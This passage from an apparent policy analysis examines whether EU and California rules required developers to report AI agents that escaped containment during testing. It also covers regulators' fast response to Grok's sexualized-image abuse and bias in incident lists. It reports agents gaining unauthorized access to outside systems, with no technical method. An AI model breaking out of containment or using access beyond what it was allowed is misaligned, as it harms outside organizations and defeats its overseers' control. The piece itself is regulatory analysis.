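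The Commission has a broader argument. It told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had worked through much of the reasoning before the incidents, in a legal memo for Apollo Research:

- The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU.
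- Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before any deployment, including deployment to the company's own staff.
- A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, partly because EU chemicals law draws a similar line between laboratory science and product development.

If engineers in a Dublin office already use an unreleased model to write code, then on Pistillo's reading that system is in service, even though no customer can buy it. But a model that only its testers have run would probably still be exempt. Whether the Act applied to a test could then depend on who else in the company was using the model that week, which has little to do with how dangerous the test was. Pistillo accepts that whether the Act applies to internal deployment remains an open question.

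The last argument depends less on when a model enters service, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks lasts throughout a model's life, including development before release. An escape could be evidence that a company had assessed those risks badly. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter described the possible violation this way. The argument seems to be the Commission's best for any model that was already on sale in the EU or went on sale later, but it is weaker for one that the company never released.

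It is unclear which models were on sale. MLex describes the models in OpenAI's case as unreleased, but KQED quotes OpenAI naming GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". If Sol was already available in Europe, the exemption would be a poor defense for that part of the incident.

The EU code is clearer than the Act. Signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to tests that the Act exempts, so a signatory that didn't report an escape would break its promise but not necessarily the law.

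| Framework | Did it cover an escape during testing? | Whom did the company have to tell? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not this one, according to state officials | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | The AI Office, if the Act applied |
| EU code | Yes, on its wording | The AI Office, but the promise is voluntary |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The state argues that it did | Nobody, but the state can sue |

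Regulators already recognized the risk. Fortune reported just before enforcement began that the Commission's list of systemic risks included loss of control and cyber offense. But developers had no clear legal duty to tell anyone when an agent escaped during a test. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging incidents case by case "is not enough for legal certainty".

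For reporting, this uncertainty has much the same effect as a gap, because a company can stay silent if it has a plausible legal argument for doing so. According to Mission Local, Reuters in early September linked OpenAI's agents to a May incident that involved a German website and that the company hadn't disclosed. If the AI Office also learned of it from the press, it lost more than three months in which it could have asked other developers to check for the same weakness.

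Another framework with the same definitions would not have closed this gap. A short amendment might, if it required developers to report any unauthorized access by their models to outside systems, including during testing. Küsters makes a similar comparison with aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on both test flights and ordinary ones.

### What the Commission has done so far

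Both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's security requests cover containment, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organizations based in the EU.

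Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies had received requests after the hacks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes two separate sets of requests. Those sent to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, and the Commission asked only selected developers of the most advanced models about security. It was therefore questioning far fewer than 30 companies about containment.

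By December 6 the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc reports that the planned investigations might be delayed until January, and that the Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office can impose nothing stronger than fines and can't keep a model off the European market. But Nemko Digital lists restricting a model's availability among the office's powers, and the Act provides for this.

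As Tech Policy Press notes, the first incident came to light just days before the Commission's new powers took effect, so the companies could also argue that the Commission can't fine them for what happened earlier.

The EU inquiries and California's lawsuit will probably require many of the same technical records, but they rest on different laws. California is asking a court to change OpenAI's practices under a general law, while the Commission may have to establish that its AI law applies. If the Commission loses the argument over the research exemption, California's case could still go ahead. This redundancy is useful, although neither authority caught the failure before it did harm.

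### The Grok images

Regulators moved much faster against Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people were using it to turn photographs of real people, some of them children, into sexualized images. About a dozen jurisdictions acted within a month. They included authorities with quite different powers:

| Authority | Action in January 2026 | What it could do |
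|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok on January 10 and 11 | Cut off access at once |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Opened an investigation on January 12 | Fine up to 10% of worldwide revenue, or ask a court to block the service |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on January 14 and demanded two days later that xAI stop | Sue for penalties and a court order |
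| European Commission | Told X on January 8 to keep its documents, and opened an investigation on January 26 | Fine up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

X limited the image feature to paying subscribers on January 9. On January 14 it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and that this restriction applied to all users.

The overlap probably sped up this correction, because Indonesia could block the service without waiting for Ofcom to finish gathering evidence. But the dates can't show which authority's action led to it, or whether public anger alone would have been enough. The Commission's formal investigation can't have prompted the January 14 restriction, because it opened 12 days later.

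Much of the later work must have been repetitive for xAI, since every investigator would want to know how the feature worked and what the company had done to prevent abuse. But the later inquiries could also check whether the correction had worked, which mattered because reporters who tested Grok afterward could still get it to produce such images.

Two differences from the case of the escaped agents help explain the speed. Anyone with an X account could see the images, so regulators didn't need a report from the company. Most regulators also relied on laws about online safety, privacy or sexual images, which apply whether or not a picture comes from AI, so they didn't have to decide first whether a model was on the market. Dozens of AI frameworks might therefore add less in a case like Grok's than in one where the evidence is inside a laboratory and only the developer knows about it.

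### What a list of incidents leaves out

Incidents are a biased sample because researchers find them by looking for failures. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 certified companies and 10% of 100 uncertified ones have a breach in a given year. A list of that year's breaches would contain 20 certified companies and 10 uncertified ones. Certified companies were one-fifth as likely to have a breach, but someone reading only the list might conclude that certification is useless or even harmful.

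Companies that look harder for incidents and publish what they find can appear worse than others, as can companies that correct their accounts. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that other developers might have had failures they hadn't disclosed. By September, Meta had also disclosed that its systems had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations.

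The harms that frameworks prevent are harder still to count. If a company's containment rules stop 99 escape attempts and fail once, the public may hear only about the failure. Developers could record each attempt their controls stopped, which control stopped it, and why the company had that control. If two controls repeatedly stopped the same attempts, investigators could switch one off in a sealed test to see whether the other was enough. They could also check whether a control had existed before any framework required it.
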